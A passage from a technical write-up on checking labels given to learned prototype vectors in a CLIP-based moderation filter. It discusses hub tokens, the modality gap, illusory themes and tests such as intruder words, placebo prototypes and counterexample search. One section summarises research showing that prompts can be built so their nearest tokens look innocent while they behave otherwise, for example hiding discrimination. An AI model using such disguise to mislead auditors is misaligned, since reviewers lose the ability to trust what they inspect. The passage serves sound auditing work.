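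Without a measured baseline, the best evidence for a label is whether the tokens are related in meaning. The list with "hated", "hates", "hate" and "homophobia" is far more convincing than the one with "pancra" and "monoxide", even though its top score is only 0.14, compared with 0.17. Suppose 50 tokens in the vocabulary concern hate. A random vector has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one of them as its nearest token, and four independent draws would all be hate words about once in a trillion lists. That figure greatly overstates the evidence for the label, because "hate", "hates" and "hated" have similar vectors, so a vector near one will be near the others. But even if the four tokens count as a single draw, the chance is only 1 in 1,000 for one prototype and about 1 in 60 for a bank of 16, so luck is a poor explanation for that list.

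The argument is weaker for "smiles", "smiley", "joyful" and "laughter". Nobody would have predicted happiness as a theme in harassment, and the vocabulary contains many tight groups of related tokens that a random vector could land near. The list is still some evidence that the prototype relates to happiness, but it is weaker evidence than an equally coherent list on a theme chosen beforehand.

### Tokens that recur in unrelated lists

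"Refused" is among the top four tokens for six of Cai and colleagues' prototypes. If tokens filled the 380 places in the 95 published lists at random, only one or two pairs of places would hold the same token, but "refused" alone accounts for 15 pairs.

Some repeats are harmless, and the other tokens in the lists help to tell which:

| Token | Lists | What the lists have in common |
|---|---|---|
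| refused | 4 self-harm, 1 harassment, 1 violence | Little: the other tokens include "melancholy", "sore", "running" and "sidewalks" |
| lum | 1 sexual, 1 shocking | Nothing obvious |
| kaitlyn | 2 sexual, 1 shocking | Perhaps photographs of women |
| schild | 2 self-harm, 1 hate | Signs and labels |
| graffiti | 3 illegal activity, 2 hate | Drawing and painting on walls |
| usair | 3 hate | The United States |

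The three lists with "usair" all belong to the hate category, for which k-means had to return 16 clusters, so it may have split one theme into three. "Graffiti" appears in two categories, but always with other words for drawing or painting, so both sets of pictures probably contained painted walls. "Refused" and "lum" are more suspicious because they appear alongside words that have little to do with one another, as a hub token would. A hub token is close to many unrelated vectors, so we learn little about any one of them from finding it in a list.

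Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed that hubs are a general feature of high-dimensional data. They generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. The average count is always 5, because each point has five nearest neighbours. In 3 dimensions the counts were fairly evenly spread. In 100 dimensions a few points, the hubs, were neighbours of very many others, while many points were neighbours of almost none. The skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetrical spread, rose from 0.12 to 5.4 for uniformly distributed points and to 19.2 for points drawn from a bell curve.

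The reason is that some points lie closer to the centre of the data than others. Put the centre at zero, and let x be a fixed point and y a random one. Their expected squared distance is:

$$E\|x - y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + E\|y\|^2$$

A point with a small norm ‖x‖ is closer, on average, to all other points. In 3 dimensions this hardly matters, since most points have a few neighbours that are much closer than average. In hundreds of dimensions nearly all distances are about the same, so a slightly smaller average distance is enough to put a point in many nearest-neighbour lists. Such points are called hubs. In most of the 50 real datasets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, hubs lay near the centres of clusters.

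In the one exception among their simulations, cosine similarity produced no hubs because the data followed a bell curve centred on the origin, so no direction was more central than any other. This exception doesn't apply to CLIP, whose embeddings lie in a cone. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (2024) demonstrates hubs in CLIP itself. When captions served as queries for photographs, some photographs came up for more than 100 different captions. To correct for this, the paper estimates each candidate's average similarity to the queries most similar to it, and subtracts a multiple of that average from the candidate's score. The same correction could push "refused" down the lists.

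A hub can also arise from something the prototypes share. Suppose most of the self-harm pictures were dark and grey, and all the self-harm prototypes contain a component for that. A token that matches this component might gain 0.10 in every list, and another 0.08 would then put it at the top of a list where the best score is 0.18. This may have happened with "refused". It appears in the self-harm lists with "notte" and "noches" (Italian and Spanish for "night" and "nights") and "wexmondays" (a hashtag for a photography competition), and in the violence list with "blackandwhitephotography", so it may mark a photographic style. One of the published labels nevertheless includes "rejection", presumably because of this token.

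Searching for the words nearest to a vector that came from images may make hubs worse. In *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) studied image labelling and word translation, where a program learns to map vectors from one space into another and then looks for the nearest neighbour. The usual method of mapping images into the label space gave more hubs and lower accuracy than mapping labels into the image space. According to *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016), this kind of training shrinks the mapped vectors towards the origin, so labels near the origin become neighbours of many mapped vectors. The result shows that hubs depend on which vectors serve as queries and which as candidates. It doesn't carry over directly to Cai and colleagues' centroids, because they didn't train such a mapping and cosine similarity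 ignores length.

Hubs in a language model's predictions can be sensible guesses. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that the tokens models most often rank among the likely next words are very common ones, largely the same in every model, and that predictions of these tokens are more accurate than predictions of others. But a high rank for "the" doesn't help someone name a vector, and this explanation doesn't cover "refused" and "kaitlyn", which aren't common enough words.

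### The gap between pictures and text

Liang and colleagues also measured the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, and the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. The average similarity was 0.47 between two pictures and 0.51 between two captions. Together, these figures imply an average similarity between a picture and an arbitrary caption of about:

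$$\frac{0.47 + 0.51 - 0.82^2}{2} \approx 0.15$$

Two captions about completely different things are therefore usually much closer to each other than either is to a picture.

The gap affects the scores in a token list more than their order. The component shared by all the tokens adds the same amount to every score against a given prototype, so the gap can't explain why "smiles" ranks above "shout". But it can explain why all of a prototype's scores are low even when the tokens obviously fit, as with "zombies" and "carnage". It also makes scores unsafe to compare between prototypes, because a score of 0.12 for one may be a better match than 0.16 for another.

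The gap also helps answer the earlier question of whether Cai and colleagues scored their centroids or the summaries of their learned prompts. The text network produces each summary, and if the summaries lay among ordinary text embeddings, even irrelevant tokens would score around 0.5. No published score is above 0.23, so Cai and colleagues most likely scored the centroids, unless training moved the learned prompts far from ordinary text.

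Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues found that it exists before training because two networks with different random weights put their outputs in different cones. They argue that training then preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the previously proposed causes in a simulated ideal case, and the gap still appeared, so the paper attributes it to contrastive training itself, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and flawed data, and reports that narrowing the gap after training can worsen a model's performance. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that nobody yet fully understands the mechanism.

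### Meanings that no token has

Cai and colleagues gave the label "Loud vocal aggression and intimidation" to one of the harassment lists, which contains "enthusi", "roar", "yell" and "shout". But "enthusi" is almost certainly the start of "enthusiasm" or "enthusiastic", and enthusiastic people who roar and shout are more likely to be cheering at a football match than bullying someone.

The token "enthusi" has only one plausible ending, but "pulsion" could be the end of several words. It is the top token in another harassment list, followed by "angst", "refusal" and "contempt", and the label mentions contempt and rejection. "Pulsion" supports that label if it comes from "repulsion", but not if it comes from "compulsion" or "propulsion".

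Whole words can mislead too. One violence list consists of "goalscorer", "hardrock", "floyd" and "escobar", with the label "Aggressive male figures associated with crime or fighting". "Floyd" could be the boxer Floyd Mayweather, which would fit the label, but it could also be the band Pink Floyd, which would fit "hardrock", or George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered in 2020. If it means George Floyd, the list is much more sensitive, because the filter might respond to pictures of protests against police violence. When a label depends on how someone completes a fragment or interprets a word, the list alone isn't enough evidence for the label.

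Some meanings have no token in any form. The most important case for moderation is implicit hate, which is expressed without slurs or openly hateful words. "They should all go back where they came from" contains only ordinary words. Suppose a space has three coordinates, for returning, home and hostility to newcomers, and no single token points along the third. "Back" lies at (1, 0, 0) and "home" at (0, 1, 0). A prototype learned from hostile posts lies at (0.3, 0.3, 0.9). Its cosine similarity with each of the two words is about 0.3, while its similarity with a hostile sentence could be 1. Its nearest tokens would be "back" and "home", so a reasonable person would label it "travel".

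A picture can also have a meaning that its parts lack. A burning cross is a symbol of the Ku Klux Klan, although "burning" and "cross" are harmless words on their own. A prototype for that image might well have "flames", "wood" and "night" as its nearest tokens.

A typical sign of this problem is a prototype that separates hateful material from the rest well but whose nearest tokens look unremarkable. Someone tidying up a filter might delete such a prototype because it seems irrelevant, and lose exactly the cases that a list of banned words would also miss. Searching for the nearest whole sentences instead of tokens can help if the collection contains implicit hate.

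### Different vectors with the same nearest tokens

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) gave early support for interpreting learned vectors by their nearest tokens in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They kept the language model T5 fixed and trained only a short sequence of vectors, placed before the input as a prompt. They then listed the five tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each trained vector. The tokens formed clear groups of related words. One list contained five forms of "technology", and another contained "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space didn't produce groups like these.

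Some neighbours matched the task. For prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, "science", "technology" and "engineering" came up often, and about a fifth of the questions are about nature or science. But when Lester and colleagues started a vector at the embedding of a possible answer, that answer was often still among its neighbours after training, so a list can partly reflect where training began. (Cai and colleagues started from random numbers, so their lists don't have this problem.) Although the lists for single vectors were coherent, the full prompts made little sense as text.

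A tidy list would be strong evidence if vectors with the same nearest tokens always did the same thing. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that they don't. They trained prompts to do one task while staying next to a text about something else:

$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\|p - e\|^2}{L}$$

Here p is the trained prompt, ℓ(p) is its error on the task, e contains the embeddings of the chosen text, L is the number of tokens in that text, and γ sets how much the closeness of p to e counts. When γ is 0, this is ordinary training. The experiments mostly used a γ of 0.01.

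They used five datasets: two of film reviews, one of news topics, one of subjective and objective sentences, and one of question types (TREC). For each dataset they tried 62 irrelevant texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. They trained every combination three times on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and then replaced each vector in the prompt with its nearest token by dot product. The overlap column gives how closely the result matched the chosen text, as an F1 score:

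| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt near irrelevant text | Relative loss | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjectivity | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Question types (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

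On four of the five datasets, the prompts overlapped with the irrelevant text by at least 94% and lost no more than about 2% of their accuracy. On the fifth, TREC, the overlap was 86%, perhaps because good prompts for it are hard to learn in any case. One prompt's tokens exactly matched a line of code that keeps a number within limits, and it graded film reviews with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary prompt.

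Khashabi and colleagues also tried texts that correctly described the task. The average loss was 1.6%, against 1.5% for the irrelevant texts, so prompts that read as accurate descriptions performed no better. The method worked better in larger models. The loss on two-grade film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The method worked badly for very short prompts, and the overlap stayed below 60% with only four vectors.

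They explain that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token, just as infinitely many points on a map share the same nearest town. They add that a prompt enters at the bottom of a deep network, and each layer after that can magnify small differences, so two prompts near the same text can have quite different effects.

The experiment proves that someone can deliberately build a misleading prompt. This matters if a company offers a filter and presents its nearest tokens as proof that it is harmless. Khashabi and colleagues describe a similar case, where a prompt for ranking job applicants discriminates against a minority while its nearest tokens form an innocent description. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such prompts. Khashabi and colleagues began every search at the embeddings of the chosen text and penalised the prompt for moving away, and nobody training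 an honest filter would do either. Where the nearest tokens differed from the chosen text, the new word sometimes suited the task. For example, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep" in a prompt for grading film reviews.

For the prototypes of Cai and colleagues, a simpler form of the problem needs no deliberate effort. A token with a cosine similarity of 0.17 accounts for 0.17², or about 3%, of the prototype's squared length. The other 97% could point almost anywhere. Take two prototypes that both have a similarity of 0.17 with "graffiti" but are otherwise exactly opposed:

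$$\cos(p, q) = 0.17^2 - (1 - 0.17^2) \approx -0.94$$

Two learned vectors can match "graffiti" equally well and still point in nearly opposite directions. Listing more tokens narrows the possibilities, but four tokens with low similarity scores still leave most of each vector undescribed. Some of the remainder may be visual detail that no text embedding captures.

How much this matters depends on how the prototype is used. To filter requests, the system compares a user's prompt with the summary of a learned prompt. No further layers follow that comparison, so two summaries that point the same way will match the same inputs. Steering is less predictable because the image generator receives the whole learned prompt, while training only made the prompt's summary resemble the centroid. Many different prompts could have the same summary and push pictures in different directions. A label based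 on tokens near the centroid is therefore a better guide to which requests the filter will catch than to how the learned prompt will change the pictures.

### Themes in meaningless lists

People also see patterns that aren't there. A list of four tokens contains six pairs. If a reader can see a connection in one out of every ten random pairs, and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one connection in a meaningless list is 1 - 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Knowing the category raises that chance, because a word such as "refused" is easier to connect with harassment when the reader already has harassment in mind.

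Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, measured how often this happens. They took vectors from inside two language models, GPT-2 and a model trained on Wikipedia, and used the unembedding read-out to list the top 30 tokens for each vector. Graduate students then looked for themes shared by at least four of the tokens. They did the same for 10 random vectors with a similar spread of values.

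| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that fit a theme, real vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Tokens that fit a theme, random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

The real vectors clearly did better, so the lists aren't just noise. But the rate for random vectors was still 16% to 23%, and the students found about one theme for every two random vectors. The kind of theme mattered a lot. In the Wikipedia model, the themes in random lists were all based on names rather than meaning or grammar, and names are common in that vocabulary. In GPT-2, the students put 4% of the tokens for random vectors in a theme based on meaning, compared with 24.9% for real ones. A list of people's names is therefore much weaker evidence than a list of words for shouting. This makes the "sexual" label doubtful for the prototype near "kaitlyn", "paige", "anushkasharma" and "lingerie", since three of those four tokens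 are names.

The students probably also missed some real themes. Geva and colleagues say the task is hard because the tokens come without context and are often fragments, rare words or words with several meanings. The students spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector, so the minute per list assumed earlier for labelling a bank may be too short, although the students' lists were much longer.

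A list can have a real theme and still suggest the wrong label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this when trying to interpret single neurons in BERT, a language model, from the sentences that activated them most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. From these alone, the neuron would seem to represent song titles. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

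To see how common this was, they had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction, and some were random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top sentences or random ones. Two people judged each set:

| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
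|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% |

Judged by their top sentences, random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. People imagining patterns explains only a small part of this, because they found far fewer patterns in random sentences. The top sentences did resemble one another. Similar sentences have similar embeddings, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood, whether or not the direction means anything in the rest of the space. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top sentences from another dataset come from a different neighbourhood and share a different theme. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different themes across the four datasets.

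The number of patterns found also varied between judges. One of the six people found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, though they didn't all see the same sets.

This result seems to conflict with that of Lester and colleagues, whose random vectors had no tidy neighbours. But they looked at tokens in a model's vocabulary, while Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at whole sentences, and ten sentences have many more properties they could share than ten tokens do. Lester and colleagues also give no figures for the random vectors. The study by Geva and colleagues is closest to the usual way of naming prototypes, and its results fall between the other two.

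*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect the neurons it studied, because each makes one particular next word more likely and this effect should be the same whatever the text is about. Its examples for each neuron also came from at least two kinds of text, though it notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly in only one kind. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) places the BERT result in a longer series of cases where interpretability methods produced convincing but misleading output. In one earlier case, a popular method for highlighting the pixels behind an image model's decision was insensitive to whether the model had been trained.

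For prototype banks, the lesson from neuron 221 applies most directly to the pictures Cai and colleagues used to support their labels. A quite different set of pictures might have led them to give the same prototype another name.

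## Testing whether a label is right

Cai and colleagues show the nearest pictures for six prototypes but report no other check on any individual label. The simplest available checks need a few people and an afternoon, while the most demanding involve changing a model and observing what it does differently. It makes sense to start with the simplest, because a label isn't ready for an experiment if two careful readers can't agree on it.

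The first test is therefore whether independent labellers agree, which the labelling procedure above already covers. Agreement shows only that people read the tokens the same way, and vague labels can inflate the score. For example, two people who both write "conflict" under a list with no theme will count as agreeing.

### Spotting the intruder

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested whether the themes that topic models produce mean anything to people, without asking anyone to name a word list. Mayhew (2013) describes the procedure in lecture slides on the study. Take the five most probable words in a topic, add one word that is improbable there but probable in another topic, shuffle the six and ask people to find the word that doesn't belong. Chang and colleagues gave these puzzles to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for three kinds of topic model. Most people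 find the added word when the other five have a clear theme; otherwise they have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

Topic models that predicted unseen text better sometimes had less meaningful topics. Designers who choose the number of prototypes by performance alone could run into the same problem.

Cai and colleagues published four tokens for each prototype, so a puzzle made from one of their lists would have five words and a chance level of 20%. Suppose ten judges work independently and the list passes if at least five of them find the intruder. For a meaningless list, the probability of a pass is:

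$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{i=5}^{10} \binom{10}{i}\, 0.2^i\, 0.8^{10-i} \approx 0.033$$

A meaningless list has a 3.3% chance of passing. That is low for one list, but it means we should expect about 0.5 false passes among 16 meaningless prototypes and almost four among 112. Requiring six correct judges lowers the probability to 0.6% and the expected number of false passes among 112 to 0.7. The stricter rule also rejects more good lists. If each judge has a 60% chance of finding the intruder in a decent but untidy list, the list passes 83% of the time under the looser rule and 63% under the stricter one.

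These figures assume that judges who see no theme pick at random, but they may all pick the same word for a reason unrelated to meaning. If "boardroom" were added to "atar", "halt", "hayat" and "hated", nearly everyone would choose it because it's long and looks different, and the list would pass on spelling alone. An intruder should therefore resemble the real tokens in length and language, and should be a fragment if they are fragments.

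The test's difficulty also depends on where the intruder comes from. A word from a graffiti list will stand out among words for shouting. A harder test would move "merica" from one of the two hate lists about the United States to the other. Judges would probably fail to find it, which would be good evidence that the lists don't deserve different labels.

A list can also pass the test easily when its label is wrong. Anyone could pick out a stray word added to "smiles", "smiley", "joyful" and "laughter", but that would not support the label "Discomforting displays of forced friendliness".

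For large banks, software can do a similar job. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) scored the top ten tokens of vectors in language models on how alike the tokens are in spelling, how alike their embeddings are, and how strongly the read-out favours a few tokens over the rest. About a quarter of the vectors in two Gemma 2 models passed all three tests, though this share depends on the cut-offs, which were set at the median of one layer. A language model's judgements, made without access to the results, matched them well (kappa = 0.83). But the spelling score strongly favours groups like "hate", "hates" and "hated" over groups like "boardroom", "offices" and "interviews", which are related only in meaning. A moderation team that used this filter would keep the prototypes that resemble a keyword list and discard many of the others.

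### Comparing with vectors that mean nothing

The only chance baseline so far for Cai and colleagues' similarity scores is a rough geometric estimate, but measuring one would take minutes. This would involve drawing a thousand random vectors, listing their nearest tokens by the same procedure and checking how high the top scores are. Mixing some of these lists in with the real ones, without telling the labellers, would also show how often people find a theme where there is none.

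Placebo prototypes would be a harder test than random directions, because real prototypes come from pictures and pictures vary in systematic ways. Cai and colleagues could generate eight pictures for each of their harmless counterpart prompts, pretend that half of them contain harassment, subtract the other half and cluster the differences as before. The resulting 16 prototypes would contain only chance differences between pictures of the same scene. If one of them had "smiles" and "joyful" as its nearest tokens, the smiling prototype in the real bank would probably have nothing to do with harassment. If labellers named 13 of the 16 real lists and 6 of the 16 placebo lists, perhaps half of the real names would be due to chance.

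Studies of sparse autoencoders show how much such comparisons matter. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a language model's internal state as a sum of a few vectors chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these vectors features and usually have another language model label each one based on the passages that activate it most.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters against autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 sampled features per autoencoder, then tried to use it to tell passages where the marked words had activated the feature from passages where they had not. In many settings, it did about as well for the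 random networks as for the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

Some explanations for the random networks were correct. Even with random weights, a network gives each token its own vector, so a feature can respond to a single word, and "the word 'dog'" can be an accurate explanation. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, but features in the random ones still responded to only one or a few tokens. When they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the explanations' scores fell to near chance. A name can therefore accurately predict when a vector responds, even if it describes something the network did not have to learn.

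*SAEBench* (2025) compared a trained and a random network, each with a billion parameters, and also found only slightly better explanation scores for the trained one. Tests that use labelled data mostly separated the two more clearly, but the random network did better on a test of whether disabling the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected. A linear classifier that reads the network's internal states was 94% accurate for the trained network and 84% for the random one, so a high classification score is weak evidence that a network has learned the concept.

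A CLIP with random weights would be too weak a baseline for Cai and colleagues' bank. Its image and text vectors would be unrelated, so its lists would be gibberish, and almost any list from the real CLIP would look good by comparison. The placebo prototypes would be a more informative baseline.

### Training the bank again

There isn't much point in naming a prototype that exists only by chance in one training run. The centroids of Cai and colleagues depend partly on chance, through the pictures the generator drew and the provisional centres from which k-means started. Rerunning k-means from new starting centres on the same 6,400 differences takes minutes. Generating 3,200 new pictures per category takes longer but tests more.

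One can compare two runs by matching their prototypes one-to-one so that the paired vectors are as similar as possible. Suppose 11 of the 16 pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.9 and the other five are below 0.5. The 11 are worth labelling, and the five are probably accidents of the clustering. Comparing vectors is safer than comparing only token lists, because the retrained vision-language model of Krojer and colleagues kept only half of its nearest tokens even though their meanings stayed similar.

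A prototype can recur in every run and still have the wrong label. For example, if a graffiti prototype came from the wording of the templates, it would recur with any random seed. New prompts by a different writer would better test whether the prototype comes from the concept or from the original writer's wording.

### Predicting which inputs match

An input test checks whether the label predicts which inputs match the prototype. Someone who knows only the label writes some inputs that should match and some that shouldn't, then checks which ones do. For Cai and colleagues' system, the test should compare prompts with the summary of the learned prompt, not with the centroid, and use the system's actual threshold.

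Suppose a prototype is labeled "riots" and matches 45 of 50 prompts about riots. It also matches 300 of 10,000 ordinary prompts, but only 60 of those 300 are about riots. The others describe rock concerts, football crowds and bonfires, so "crowds and fire" would be a better label. Testing only the 50 prompts about riots would have missed this and made "riots" look like an excellent label.

*FADE* (2025) scores these two questions separately, as responsiveness (whether the vector reacts to examples of the concept) and purity (whether it reacts to little else). It also scores clarity (whether the description is specific enough to write examples from) and faithfulness (whether changing the vector changes the model's output in the way described). In its experiments, methods that rely on a single score often gave incomplete or misleading descriptions.

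The most demanding way to test a label on inputs is to search for counterexamples. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for features that supposedly represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of language model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that were most clearly more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into the web text. A feature that represents reasoning shouldn't respond to three stray words, but between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. These percentages include small effects and count only the most effective of several ways of inserting the tokens, so the upper figure is a generous estimate of how often the attack works. Large effects were still common, appearing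 in 66 of the 100 features in one Gemma 3 model.

Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro test the labels of 248 of the surviving features. In up to ten attempts per feature, it proposed what the feature was detecting, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the activation disappeared. None of the 248 kept its label. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

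A score of 0 out of 248 shows that the label "reasoning" was too ambitious, but the test was also very strict. Few detectors of any kind would pass ten rounds against an opponent who can write anything to fool them. For a filter, the error rate on ordinary traffic matters at least as much as whether someone can fool it at all. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, since a model could spread reasoning over many features.

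The same test is easy to set up for the prototype near "hated", "hates", "hate" and "homophobia". The prompts "A man who hates Mondays" and "a lecture on the history of homophobia" contain these tokens but aren't hateful, while "A sign telling the neighbours to go back where they came from" describes something hateful without using any of them. If the first two prompts match and the third doesn't, the prototype detects particular words, and a label such as "words for hatred" would be more accurate than "hate".

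If users write in languages other than English, some of the test inputs should be in those languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that vectors which promote toxic words in multilingual models do so in several languages, and that toxic prompts in different languages activate the same vectors. An English-only test would miss some of the inputs that activate such a vector.

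### Labels from tokens and labels from examples

A label can come from a vector's nearest tokens or from the inputs that most activate the vector. The second method takes far more computation because it requires running a model over a large collection of text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods and tested the resulting labels on both inputs and outputs.

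The experiment covered 12,160 vectors from four language models: 4,160 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 single neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence. The first was the five passages that activated the vector most, though most descriptions of this kind were reused from published ones. The second was the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the unembedding read-out. The third was the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most when the vector was amplified while the model processed 32 random passages.

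For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the vector and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the vector more strongly on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers amplified or suppressed the vector at four strengths while the model continued three openings such as "I think", which gave 12 short texts. They did the same with two randomly chosen vectors. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so a useless description would pass one time in three.

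Each cell below gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. Some features come from the running state that a model passes from layer to layer, and others from the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately.

| Features | Activating passages | Read-out | Token changes | All evidence pooled | Three descriptions joined |
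|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, running state | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1, running state | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1, feed-forward | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2, running state | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
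| GPT-2, feed-forward | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

On the input test, descriptions from passages beat descriptions from tokens in every row, usually by a wide margin. The descriptions from tokens came close only for Gemma's running state. Someone who wants to know what a filter will catch should therefore not rely on tokens alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that tokens do better on the output test, but their figures only partly support this. The token read-out scored clearly higher for Gemma's running state (56.5% against 49.2%) and for the Llama neurons (45.8% against 36.9%), but clearly lower for Llama's running state (64.2% against 71.8%). Elsewhere the difference was small.

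All the output figures look better than they are, because a third of bad descriptions pass by luck. If a share g of the descriptions is good enough to pass every time and the rest are guesses, the observed share s is g + (1 - g)/3, so:

$$g = \frac{s - 1/3}{1 - 1/3}$$

For Gemma's running state, this lowers 49.2% to 24% for descriptions from passages, 56.5% to 35% for those from the read-out, and 66.9% to 50% for the joined descriptions. For Gemma's feed-forward features, descriptions from passages passed 35.1% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

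The input test has no such fixed chance level. Sparse features are inactive on most text, so a wrong description usually produces a tie at zero and fails. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a wrong description should pass about half the time. This probably explains much of the 85.6% that descriptions from passages scored on the Llama neurons. The test is also more lenient than Ma and colleagues' attack in one respect, because Gemini had instructions to use the description's words in its sentences, and one strongly activating token per sentence was enough. A feature that detects the word "war" would pass with the label "armed conflict".

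Combining the evidence worked best almost everywhere, apparently because passages show what activates a vector, while tokens show what the vector makes the model write. One feature was active on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither topic is a good label by itself, but together they suggest "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared passage-based and token-based descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed the tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the tokens gave a broader version of the concept, and in 13% the two had no clear connection.

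Pooling all the evidence in one prompt was generally better for the input test, and joining three finished descriptions was usually better for the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that format plays a part, because a long, detailed description gives a writer more chances to include an activating word, while short ones are easier to match with a text. The exception was neurons, for which the read-out alone had the best output score.

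Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features, and their ratings broadly confirmed the pattern. They preferred descriptions made from passages for inputs, from tokens for outputs, and from the combination for both, though the tokens' lead on outputs was smaller than expected. Outputs are hard for people to judge because one vector's effect on a few lines of text can be subtle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy. They add that a description made from tokens can't capture a feature that words don't naturally express, such as one that tracks position in the text.

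Token lists can also help find the missing examples. Some features, called dead features, never respond to anything in the reference text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 and tried about 1,600 prompts on each, made from its tokens or its token-based descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the running state and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that opens a text. With so many attempts per feature, some features would probably have responded to unrelated tokens too. Still, the method takes little compute and offers a way to look for inputs that a moderation dataset doesn't contain.

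In Cai and colleagues' bank, the pictures closest to each prototype serve the same purpose as activating passages. Based on these results, the simplest improvement would be to publish those pictures beside every token list, instead of only for six prototypes.

### Changing the vector

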